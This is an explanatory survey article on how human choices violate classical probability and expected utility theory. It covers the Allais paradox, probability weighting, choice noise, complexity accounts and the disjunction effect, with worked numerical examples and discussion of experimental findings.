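# Violations of Classical Probability and Expected Utility in Human Judgement, and the Quantum Probability Models Proposed to Explain Them

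## The rules that classical probability and expected utility impose

Classical probability is the standard mathematics of how likely events are, and expected utility theory is a rule for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. Economists and psychologists long used the two together as their basic account of how people judge and choose, but experiments since the 1950s have found patterns that do not fit. In the Allais paradox, many people make a pair of choices between gambles that no assignment of utilities can explain. In the disjunction effect, people accept a second bet when told they won the first, and also when told they lost it, but refuse when they do not know the result. People also judge "A and B" more probable than B alone (the conjunction fallacy), or "A or B" less probable than A alone (the disjunction fallacy).

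Since the late 1990s some psychologists, economists and physicists have modelled these patterns with the probability rules of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. They use the mathematics because it relaxes some of the constraints of classical probability. Busemeyer, Franco and colleagues (2011) present the idea this way in *A quantum theoretical explanation for probability judgment errors*. Whether the data justify such a large change depends on which rule each pattern breaks, and the rule varies between patterns.

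A descriptive theory sets out how people choose or judge, and a normative theory sets out how they ought to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), expected utility still has wide support as a norm, although researchers no longer generally accept it as a description. An experiment can show that the description is wrong, but showing that the norm is wrong takes an argument that the people who depart from it are being reasonable. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais paradox*, finds that the French economist Maurice Allais offered the paradox as an argument of this kind, about "the rational man", and that economists only later turned it into an empirical refutation.

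### Four rules of probability

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave classical probability its standard form in 1933. It starts from a single set of possibilities, exactly one of which will come true, and defines an event as a subset of that set. For one roll of a die, the possibilities are the six faces, and "even" is the subset {2, 4, 6}. A probability function P assigns each event a number, subject to three axioms set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). No number is negative, the whole set has probability 1, and if two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

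The last axiom is additivity. It gives P(even) = 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. Where two events overlap, simple addition would count the shared part twice, so the general formula subtracts it once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For one roll of a fair six-sided die, the probability of "odd or less than 4" is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6. The 2/6 is subtracted because the faces 1 and 3 belong to both events.

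Three more rules follow, illustrated with a made-up weather record. Suppose 100 days divide up as below, and someone picks one at random.

| | Rain | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Calm | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Monotonicity means that an event cannot be more probable than a wider event that contains it. For any events A and B, "A and B" cannot be more probable than B, and "A or B" cannot be less probable than A. In the weather example, "rain and wind" has probability 0.30, "rain" has 0.45, and "rain or wind" has 0.55. "Rain" cannot be less probable than "rain and wind" because its probability is that of windy rain plus that of calm rain, and the probability of calm rain cannot be negative.

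A joint probability, the probability that two things both hold, also does not depend on order. "Windy and rainy" and "rainy and windy" describe the same 30 days. A joint probability can be calculated in steps using conditional probability, the probability of A given B, which is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Starting with wind, 0.40 of the days are windy and 3/4 of those have rain, which gives 0.30. Starting with rain, 0.45 of the days are rainy and 2/3 of those are windy, which also gives 0.30. Under classical probability, the two conditional probabilities can differ, but the two products must be equal.

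This rule applies to a single fixed function P. If answering one question changes what a person believes, the answer to the next question reflects a different P, so answers that depend on the order of the questions do not contradict the rule.

The law of total probability makes the probability of rain an average of its probabilities on windy and on calm days, weighted by how common each kind of day is:

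P(rain) = 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45

The law of total probability has a short derivation. Every rainy day is either windy or calm, so additivity splits P(rain) into two joint probabilities, and the definition of conditional probability turns each of them into a product. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes the law as a way of accounting for unknown facts, in which someone who does not know whether it is windy sums over both cases. The result is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it must lie between them. If they are fixed at 0.25 and 0.75, the probability of rain stays within that range however often the wind blows.

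Kolmogorov attached a probability function to a "complex of conditions" that one can repeat without limit, and he motivated additivity by counting (Vovk, 2026, *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*). Over many repetitions, the number of times that either of two exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate counts, so it seems right for their probabilities to add too. On this view, the axioms relate probabilities that hold under the same conditions. They do not specify how the chance of rain in one town compares with the chance in another.

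### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Probabilities alone do not settle a choice, because people also care about what they stand to get. Expected utility theory gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, which measures how much the person wants it. The value of a gamble is the sum of those utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If someone assigns a utility of 0 to £0, 0.7 to £50 and 1 to £100, a coin toss for £100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while a certain £50 has a utility of 0.7. They take the £50, even though the toss pays the same amount on average. Expected utility theory therefore allows for caution about risk.

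To find them, theorists ask what a person's preferences must be like for any such utility function to exist. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the founding answer in 1947, for gambles with stated probabilities. A 1952 version that Mongin uses has three conditions: the person can rank all gambles consistently, the ranking is continuous in a technical sense, and it satisfies the independence axiom. Some utility function reproduces the person's preferences if and only if they meet all three conditions.

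Independence is the condition at stake in the Allais paradox. Let p, q and r be gambles and let α be a probability above 0 and below 1. Then

p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

In words, mixing both options with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which option a person prefers. The person above prefers a sure £50 to the toss for £100. Suppose a second coin toss decides whether they get the option they chose, and tails pays nothing. The options become a 50% chance of £50, worth 0.35, and a 25% chance of £100, worth 0.25, so they still prefer the first. If tails instead pays £100 whichever option they chose, the values rise to 0.85 and 0.75. The gap is still 0.10 because the shared part adds the same amount to both. Allais built his pairs of gambles so that only a shared part changes from one pair to the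 other.

The calculation also assumes what Mongin calls the principle of compound lotteries. A person has to treat "win two coin tosses in a row and get £100" as the same as a 25% chance of £100. The arithmetic is correct, but people may not see the two descriptions as the same option.

### The sure-thing principle

Outside casinos and laboratories, people are rarely told the probabilities of events. The American statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to cases where the probabilities are not given in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His system derives both a person's utilities and their subjective probabilities, or degrees of confidence in events, from their preferences.

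The sure-thing principle, a central idea of the system, says that someone who would choose an act if an event happened, and would also choose it if the event did not happen, should choose it without knowing which. Savage introduced it with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant to the purchase. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and also if he knew the Republican was, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Savage wrote that, apart possibly from the assumption of a consistent ranking, no other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance".

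The reasoning holds only if the purchase does not affect the election. Suppose buying is worth 2 if the first candidate wins and 12 if the second wins, while not buying is worth 1 and 11. Buying is better by 1 in either case. But if buying guaranteed the first candidate's victory and not buying guaranteed the second's, the buyer would get 2 and the non-buyer 11.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show how the story serves as an informal motive for two of Savage's formal postulates. Savage did not make the story itself an axiom because that would have required technical definitions of knowledge and possibility. The first postulate, P2, is what most decision theorists now call the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, P2 requires that changing those shared consequences not affect which act the person prefers.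 For example, if two bets differ only on windy days and both pay £10 on calm ones, raising the calm-day payment to £100 in both must not change the person's preference between them. The other postulate, P3, requires a person who prefers one outcome to another to keep that preference whichever event the outcomes depend on.

Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for someone with a consistent ranking, P2 is equivalent to a rule of case-by-case reasoning like the businessman's, though the two look different. Under this rule, an act that is at least as good as another in every case is at least as good overall.

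P2, the sure-thing principle, also closely resembles independence, and participants in the debates of the early 1950s, including Allais, often conflated them. Mongin stresses that they are not mathematically equivalent. Independence is about mixing gambles whose probabilities are given, while the sure-thing principle is about acts and events and can be stated without probabilities.

### Which rules the experiments put in question

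The Allais choices break a rule about how probabilities and utilities should determine preferences. The experimenter states every probability, so participants do not have to estimate any. A person could work out each probability correctly and still choose as Allais predicted, and Allais claimed that some people who choose this way know the probability calculus well. The Allais paradox alone is therefore not evidence against classical probability.

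A person can violate independence and still have coherent probabilities, even though Savage's proof that subjective probabilities are additive relies heavily on the sure-thing principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on descriptive decision theory explains that the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler dropped this principle, strengthened another of Savage's axioms, and still obtained preferences that rest on an ordinary probability function.

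Conjunction errors involve reported probabilities, not utilities. When people rate it more likely that a woman called Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, their ratings directly contradict monotonicity, if they mean what they appear to mean. The disjunction fallacy breaks the corresponding rule for "or".

The disjunction effect is harder to classify. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, presented it as a violation of the sure-thing principle, a rule about preference. Many later writers have also treated it as a violation of the law of total probability. They argue that if the share of people who bet again is high after a win and high after a loss, the share among people who do not know the result should lie between those two figures, but it is lower than both. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*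 (2011) goes further and holds that any violation of the sure-thing principle also violates classical probability.

That inference does not go through. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, point out that telling people the result is not the same as conditioning on it. It is something the experimenter does, and it creates a new situation with a probability function of its own. Write Pᵣ for the situation in which people learn the result of the first bet, and Pᵤ for the one in which they do not. The law holds inside each:

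Pᵣ(bet) = P(win) × Pᵣ(bet given win) + P(loss) × Pᵣ(bet given loss)

Pᵤ(bet) = P(win) × Pᵤ(bet given win) + P(loss) × Pᵤ(bet given loss)

The experiments compare Pᵤ(bet), measured when the result is unknown, with two conditional probabilities measured when the result is revealed. No axiom of classical probability connects Pᵤ(bet) to those two probabilities. This fits Kolmogorov's account, in which a probability function belongs to a particular set of conditions, because revealing the result changes the conditions.

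Gelastopoulos and Le Mens show that what looks like a dramatic disjunction effect can arise without anyone violating the sure-thing principle. In their example, half of a population would bet again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. Then 50% bet after a win, 50% after a loss and 0% when they don't know the outcome. This doesn't violate the principle, because nobody would bet in both known cases. Both equations also hold. With even odds of winning, the first is 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, and in the second every probability of betting is zero.

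They also construct the reverse case, in which half the people bet after either result but not when the result is unknown, and the other half bet only when it is unknown. Everyone violates the sure-thing principle, but the share who bet is 50% in all three conditions, so the law of total probability holds. The principle therefore does not follow from the law, and the claim in the 2011 paper is wrong as stated.

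The data conflict with classical probability only if one adds the premise that people who do not know the result behave like a blend of people who know they won and people who know they lost. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, explain what this premise means in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates with the other or defects. If "the opponent defects" refers to what the opponent actually does, the law of total probability holds trivially, whatever the data. If it refers to what the participant expects, then using the choices of informed players as the conditional probabilities treats an expectation as knowledge. Every uninformed player would have to be privately certain of the opponent's move. This is a strong and not very plausible psychological assumption, so data that conflict with it give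 reason to doubt the assumption before doubting probability theory.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens acknowledge that the objection based on revealed results does not cover every experiment. In some, the participants guess the unknown outcome before choosing, and nobody reveals it to them.

Some of the confusion comes from similar names. The disjunction effect is a pattern of choice, and the disjunction fallacy is a pattern of judgement in which "A or B" gets a lower rating than A. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) uses the term "disjunction fallacies" in the middle of its discussion of the disjunction effect. "Disjunction effect" is itself ambiguous. Some authors mean a person who violates the sure-thing principle, and others mean a population in which the share of takers is lower when the result is unknown than after either known result. As the two invented populations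 show, either can occur without the other. Observing the individual pattern directly requires the same person's choice in all three conditions.

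## The Allais paradox and how often people show it

Allais published his best-known example in 1953, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Later experimenters turned these into $1 million and $5 million. In the first problem a person chooses between

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and in the second between

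- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. No utility function allows that pair, whatever value the person puts on money. Choosing A over B means

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0)

Choosing D over C means

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0)

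and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m)

which is the reverse of what the first choice implied.

Mongin shows how this breaks the independence axiom. Let L be a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. In both problems, the person chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of L. The other 89% pays $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second, whichever they pick. Someone who prefers $1 million to L should take A and C, and someone who prefers L should take B and D. Economists call the A-and-D pattern the common-consequence effect because only the shared 89% changes between the problems.

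Allais also devised a second kind of problem, now known as the common-ratio problem. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it famous in their 1979 article on prospect theory, in a version usually quoted in dollars. People choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, which are the same two options with the chances of winning divided by four. In the first problem 80% took the certain $3,000, and in the second 65% took the chance of $4,000. The first choice implies

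u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000) + 0.20u(0)

The second implies

0.20u(4,000) + 0.80u(0) > 0.25u(3,000) + 0.75u(0)

Subtracting 0.75u(0) and multiplying by four gives

0.80u(4,000) + 0.20u(0) > u(3,000)

so the two choices again contradict each other. If the same people answered both problems, at least 45% of them made the contradictory pair, because 80% and 65% add up to 145%.

Kahneman and Tversky also gave 72 people two common-consequence problems, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. In the first problem, 59 people took the certain prize, but in the second only 12 took the safer option. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) calculate from these counts in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty* that at most 35% of the participants made choices consistent with expected utility.

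### Allais's defence and Savage's reply

Allais thought A and D a reasonable pair for a very prudent person. He argued that the outcomes of a gamble are complementary, meaning that how much each one matters depends on the others. In the first problem, only the 1% chance of nothing keeps the person from being certain of a fortune. In the second, the person will probably get nothing anyway, and Allais remarked that the extra one chance in a hundred has little effect there. He expected complementarity to matter most when someone compares a certain gain with a risky one and the sums are large relative to what they own. Expected utility theory rules out complementarity because it gives each outcome its own utility and adds them up.

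The dispute peaked at a 1952 conference on risk in Paris, where Allais led the French side and Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson led the American side. According to Mongin, Allais cared more about whether a person was rational than about whether their particular choices were. He proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", in which researchers first identify rational people on other grounds and then observe how they choose. In the 1970s a few of his followers tried this by asking participants why they chose as they did.

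Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he had at first preferred A and D himself, and that he still felt their attraction. He then rewrote the problems as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With Allais's prizes, the table looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| B | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| C | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5m | $0 |

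If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D, so those tickets are no reason to prefer either option in either problem. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. Savage concluded that he should choose the same way in both problems, so he changed his second choice from D to C and described the change as correcting an error.

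Savage's argument depends on the sure-thing principle, which requires people to evaluate each group of tickets separately. Allais denied that they should, so the table does not refute him. But if people choose A and D because they overlook the common part, showing it to them clearly, as the table does, should make the pattern rarer.

### Weighting probabilities and avoiding nothing

Most economists who wanted to describe the Allais choices kept utilities and changed how probabilities enter the calculation. In rank-dependent utility, a person ranks the outcomes from best to worst and transforms probabilities with a weighting function w, where w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The weight on an outcome is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Setting u(0) = 0, the four options are worth

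A: u(1m)

B: w(0.10)u(5m) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)]u(1m)

C: w(0.11)u(1m)

D: w(0.10)u(5m)

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a weighting function in 1992 that rises steeply near 0 and near 1 and is flatter in between:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With their estimate for gains, γ = 0.61, the weighting function gives w(0.10) = 0.186, w(0.11) = 0.195 and w(0.99) = 0.912. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.186 × 1.2 + (0.912 − 0.186) = 0.949, so the person takes A. D is worth 0.223 and C is worth 0.195, so they also take D. With the same utilities and no weighting, they would take B and D. Weighting changes only the first choice because going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009.

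The same function also produces the Kahneman and Tversky pattern in the common-ratio problem for anyone whose utility for $3,000 is between 61% and 90% of their utility for $4,000. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in the same 1992 article, weights gains and losses separately and measures both from a reference point, such as the person's current wealth. When every outcome is a gain, as here, its calculation is the same as that of rank-dependent utility. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends risk-weighted expected utility, a related theory from philosophy that treats Allais preferences as rational.

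Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues propose that people are averse to receiving nothing. In the standard problems, the certain option is also the only one that rules out a payoff of zero, so an attraction to certainty and an aversion to zero lead to the same choices. To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave 96 people six pairs of options. In each pair, the safer option had an 11% chance of paying $8, and the riskier one had a 10% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying nothing. With the remaining 89% chance, both options paid the same amount, which was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20 depending on the pair.

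Only the $8 pair contains a certain option, so someone attracted to certainty should choose the safer option there and the riskier one in the other five pairs. Someone averse to getting nothing should choose the riskier option only in the $0 pair, where either option could pay nothing. Nobody showed the first pattern, 14% showed the second, and 52% made the same choice in all six pairs, as expected utility requires.

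This result is evidence against a special attraction to complete certainty, but not against probability weighting. With the function above and utility equal to the amount of money, cumulative prospect theory predicts exactly the sequence that the 14% chose. The more specific evidence comes from follow-up tests in which the researchers replaced a zero payoff with $1. They concluded that participants were reacting to zero itself rather than to small payoffs in general.

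### When the pattern appears and when it reverses

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) provide the broadest survey of the common-consequence problem in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*. They collected and re-analysed the original data instead of combining published test results. The published version covers 81 experiments in 29 studies. The figures here come from an earlier manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues, which covers 83 experiments in 30 studies and 9,152 pairs of choices.

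They classified each person's two choices as consistent with expected utility (A and C, or B and D), the Allais pattern (A and D) or its reverse (B and C). Both patterns violate expected utility, so comparing how often they occur shows whether people tend to depart from the theory in the direction Allais expected. The Allais pattern was significantly more common than its reverse in 38 of the 83 experiments and significantly less common in 17, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The other 28 showed no clear difference.

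The results vary widely with the design. In the survey, Conlisk (1989) and Huck and Müller (2012) changed one design feature at a time. *The reverse Allais paradox* (Blavatskyy, 2013), also in the survey, found the opposite of what Allais predicted.

| Experiment | Allais pattern | Reverse | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, original wording, millions in imaginary money | 43.6% | 6.8% | 49.6% |
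| Conlisk, same prizes, options split into three steps | 10.8% | 17.0% | 72.2% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, millions in imaginary money | 33.9% | 15.5% | 50.6% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, small imaginary prizes | 15.4% | 5.8% | 78.8% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, small real prizes | 18.5% | 7.1% | 74.4% |
| Huck and Müller, students, small real prizes | 6.8% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Blavatskyy, small real prizes, even split | 4.3% | 44.3% | 51.4% |

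Across the whole data set, describing the options as plain lists of prizes and chances makes the Allais pattern about 13.5 percentage points more likely than describing them in stages or as frequencies. This fits the prediction from Savage's table, and Conlisk's three-step version nearly removes the pattern. These results do not show that anyone came to accept Savage's principle, because people may just find the staged problem easier, as Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest.

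People also show the pattern more often when the prizes are larger. In their statistical model, multiplying the top prize by ten raises the probability of the pattern by about 11 percentage points when the money is real and 4 when it is imaginary. Real money by itself appears to lower the probability by about 10 points, but that estimate is no longer statistically significant after accounting for similarities between experiments from the same article. Huck and Müller's Dutch sample separates the effects of prize size and real money more directly. With small prizes, it made little difference whether the money was real, while imaginary millions roughly doubled the rate.

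The high consistency at small stakes is weaker support for expected utility than it looks. In Allais's design, the higher prize is five times the middle one. When the prizes are $5 and $25, most people will readily accept a 1% chance of getting nothing in exchange for a 10% chance of $25, and they will do so in both choices. Cumulative prospect theory predicts the same if utility is close to proportional to money. An experiment can reveal a violation only among people who are close to switching between the options, and in the survey the Allais pattern becomes more common as the middle prize approaches the highest one.

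The reversed paradox depends on how the riskier option splits its probability. Allais's option B moves 10 percentage points of probability from the middle prize to the highest prize and 1 point to nothing. The chances of winning in the second problem, 11% and 10%, then look almost the same, which may encourage people to choose the bigger prize. In Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment, the split was even. The riskier option in the first problem offered a 25% chance of the highest prize, 50% of the middle prize and 25% of nothing. The second problem offered a choice between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the highest. Ten times as many people chose the riskier option in the first problem and the safer one in the second as did the opposite.

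The weighting function from 1992 cannot produce that reversal, because for these probabilities it allows only consistent choices or the Allais pattern, whatever the utilities. So a theory built to explain why people choose A and D fails in a problem that differs only in its numbers.

### What choice noise can explain

People who face the same choice twice do not always answer the same way, and this randomness can produce what looks like a common-ratio effect. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, but random noise of a fixed size disturbs each comparison. If a second problem divides the chances of winning by four, the difference in expected utility is also divided by four but the noise is not, so choices move closer to 50–50. With a standard logistic form for the noise, a person who picks the safer option 80% of the time in the first problem picks it about 59% of the time in the second.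 The share of safe choices falls by 21 points even though the person's underlying preferences satisfy independence.

Noise of this kind cannot take the safe share below half, but in Kahneman and Tversky's data that share fell to 35%. Explaining that figure requires a more flexible account, in which people with different preferences make errors at different rates. For example, 60% of a population might prefer the safer option in both problems and 40% the riskier one. In the first problem, the safe group never errs and the risky group chooses at random, so 60% + 20% = 80% choose the safer option. In the second, the safe group chooses at random and the risky group errs one time in eight, so 30% + 5% = 35% do. These shares match the classic finding exactly, even though everyone's real preferences fit expected utility. But nothing in the theory explains why the error rates should change this way.

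In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to get around the problem by asking for valuations. For instance, a participant states the certain amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the amount for which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility requires the two amounts to be equal, and under common assumptions noise should not push one systematically above the other. In an online experiment with 900 people, they found no systematic common-ratio preference. The same participants also made ordinary paired choices, and the researchers used these choices to show how noise can create the common-ratio effect in people who lack the preference.

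Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute this conclusion in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (April 2026). They argue that adding independent noise to the expected utility of each gamble represents the theory poorly, since the resulting preferences almost never satisfy independence. In an alternative model, a person's utility for money varies from moment to moment, but their preferences at each moment obey expected utility. Dividing the chances by four then does not change how often the person plays safe, so playing safe less often counts as evidence against the theory.

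Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that average valuations can suggest a common-ratio preference where none exists. Suppose someone with utility √x states the certain amount they value as much as an 80% chance of $30. The expected utility is 0.8 × √30 = 4.38, which corresponds to $19.20. Noise that moves the utility up or down by 1 with equal chance raises the average stated amount to $20.20, because squaring enlarges the upward errors more than the downward ones. If both chances are multiplied by 0.4, the person compares a 40% chance of the stated amount with a 32% chance of $30. The same noise then has 2.5 times the effect on the utility of the stated amount, and the average rises to $25.45. This difference looks like a common-ratio preference, though the person has none. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with other levels of noise and risk aversion, almost any pair of average valuations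 is compatible with expected utility.

They propose a stricter test, under which an experiment shows a common-ratio effect only if at least half of the participants choose the safe option in the first problem and at least half choose the risky option in the second, with a clear majority in at least one of them. By this standard, 41% of 143 earlier common-ratio experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse. Under the looser standard, which requires only that fewer participants choose the safe option in the second problem than in the first, 79% show the effect. In the experiments of McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each occur 10% of the time under the strict test.

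The strict test handles ordinary noise well, but it would mistake the population above, whose error rates change, for one showing a clear common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that allowing so much freedom makes expected utility nearly impossible to reject. When they simulated choices by people who follow prospect theory, the permissive standard detected a violation in 3 of 10,000 runs, and the strict test detected one in 9,727.

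Both sides agree that the choice of prizes and probabilities matters. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested 3,645 combinations on one hypothetical person who chooses according to prospect theory, and only 383 produced a common-ratio reversal. Earlier experimenters had mostly used values close to those where a reversal is likely.

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) asked 2,102 people to give valuations across 20 combinations of probabilities and to make related choices. They found both Allais effects near the classic numbers. Elsewhere, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect often reversed. The reversal was stronger when the riskier option had a lower chance of the high prize. This chance had the same influence in the survey of 83 experiments, in its comparison of uneven with even splits. The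 survey's result comes mainly from choices and this one mainly from valuations, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to either method. Preferences varied greatly between individuals, and the most common combination accounted for only 15% of observations.

### Mistakes caused by complexity

Both probability weighting and expected utility assume that people choose according to some attitude to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the behaviour that inspired probability weighting also occurs without risk. His participants valued sets of 100 boxes rather than answering the Allais problems. One set, for example, had 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all the boxes, which in this example is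 $22.50 for certain.

Any answer other than $22.50 for this mirror is a mistake. Yet people undervalued mirrors in which most boxes held money and overvalued mirrors in which few did, as they did with lotteries. Averaged over the tasks, the distortion was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who made larger errors on mirrors also departed further from expected value on lotteries (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that much of what researchers attribute to risk preferences comes from the difficulty of combining many separate amounts into one value. In a student sample paid five times as much, the distortion was smaller in both versions, and was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

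Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attribute the results to a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also notes that careless answers tend to fall near the middle of the price list. This makes small chances look overvalued and large ones undervalued, and it can create a correlation between how people value mirrors and lotteries.

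In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. He shows that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of mirrors still departs from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, and valuations of mirrors still correlate with valuations of lotteries. Careless answers would shift the averages in the same direction, however, so the averages are not conclusive. The exchange does establish that people who understood the task were much more likely to value mirrors correctly than to value lotteries at their expected value, so complexity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

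Experiments that use simple choices instead of a price list might help settle this, but their results conflict. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made almost the same choices between lotteries as between mirrors, while Simonsohn reports a study by George Wu that found large differences. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of identifying mistaken choices under risk, including Oprea's approach of looking for the same pattern where it is clearly an error. The methods classified different choices as mistakes and led to conflicting conclusions about people's real risk preferences.

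## The disjunction effect in gambles and the prisoner's dilemma

Tests of the disjunction effect keep the options the same and vary whether the person knows how an earlier event turned out, whereas Allais varied the prizes and chances between problems.

### The two-stage gamble

Tversky and Shafir asked 98 people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and asked whether they would play it again. Each person answered three versions of the question. In the first version they had won the initial gamble. In the second, given a week later, they had lost it, and in the third, given ten days after that, they did not know the result. 69% would play again after a win and 59% after a loss, but only 36% would when the result was unknown.

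If people who do not know the result behaved like a blend of winners and losers, which classical probability does not itself require, the law of total probability would tie the last figure to the other two. Let w be the probability of having won. Then

P(play) = w × 0.69 + (1 − w) × 0.59 = 0.59 + 0.10w

This ranges from 0.59 when w is 0 to 0.69 when w is 1, and is 0.64 for a fair coin, so no value of w brings it near 0.36.

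Each person's set of three answers tests the sure-thing principle more directly. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, tabulate these for the original experiment. Of the 98 people, 40 would play after either result, but 26 of those 40 refused when they did not know the result. Another 12 would refuse after either result, but 4 of them played when they did not know it. In total, 30 people violated the principle.

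Broekaert and his co-authors object to drawing such strong conclusions from single answers, because a person who chooses with some randomness can give an inconsistent set of answers by chance. But randomness alone does not fit the 1992 data well. Someone who generally wants to play but sometimes wavers should be about as likely to refuse in one version as in another. Yet 26 people refused only when the result was unknown, compared with 6 who refused only after the win and 11 who refused only after the loss.

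Everyone also saw the unknown version last, so people might have become less keen on gambling over the weeks. A second experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Tversky and Shafir gave each version to a separate group of 71 people, and the effect remained, with 69% playing after a win, 57% after a loss and 38% when the result was unknown.

On its own, this second experiment could not have shown that anyone broke the sure-thing principle. If 69% would play after a win and 57% after a loss, the two groups must overlap by at least 26%, because 69 + 57 exceeds 100 by 26. The principle requires those people to play when the result is unknown, and 38% did. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens turn this into a general test. Writing x for the share who would play in each condition, the principle implies

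x(win) + x(loss) − 1 ≤ x(unknown) ≤ x(win) + x(loss)

They prove that whenever the three shares satisfy both inequalities, everyone in the population could be obeying the principle. Data from separate groups can therefore reveal only large violations.

### Choosing for reasons

Tversky and Shafir thought that people play again for different reasons after a win and after a loss. A winner can risk part of the winnings, and a loser can try to get the money back. Someone who does not know the result has neither reason, even though one of the two will turn out to apply. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) generalised the idea in *Reason-based choice*, arguing that people facing a difficult choice look for reasons that resolve the conflict and justify the decision to themselves and others.

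The explanation also assumes that people are reluctant to work through each possible outcome. Tversky and Shafir supported this by observing that people obey the sure-thing principle once they are aware of their preference under each outcome.

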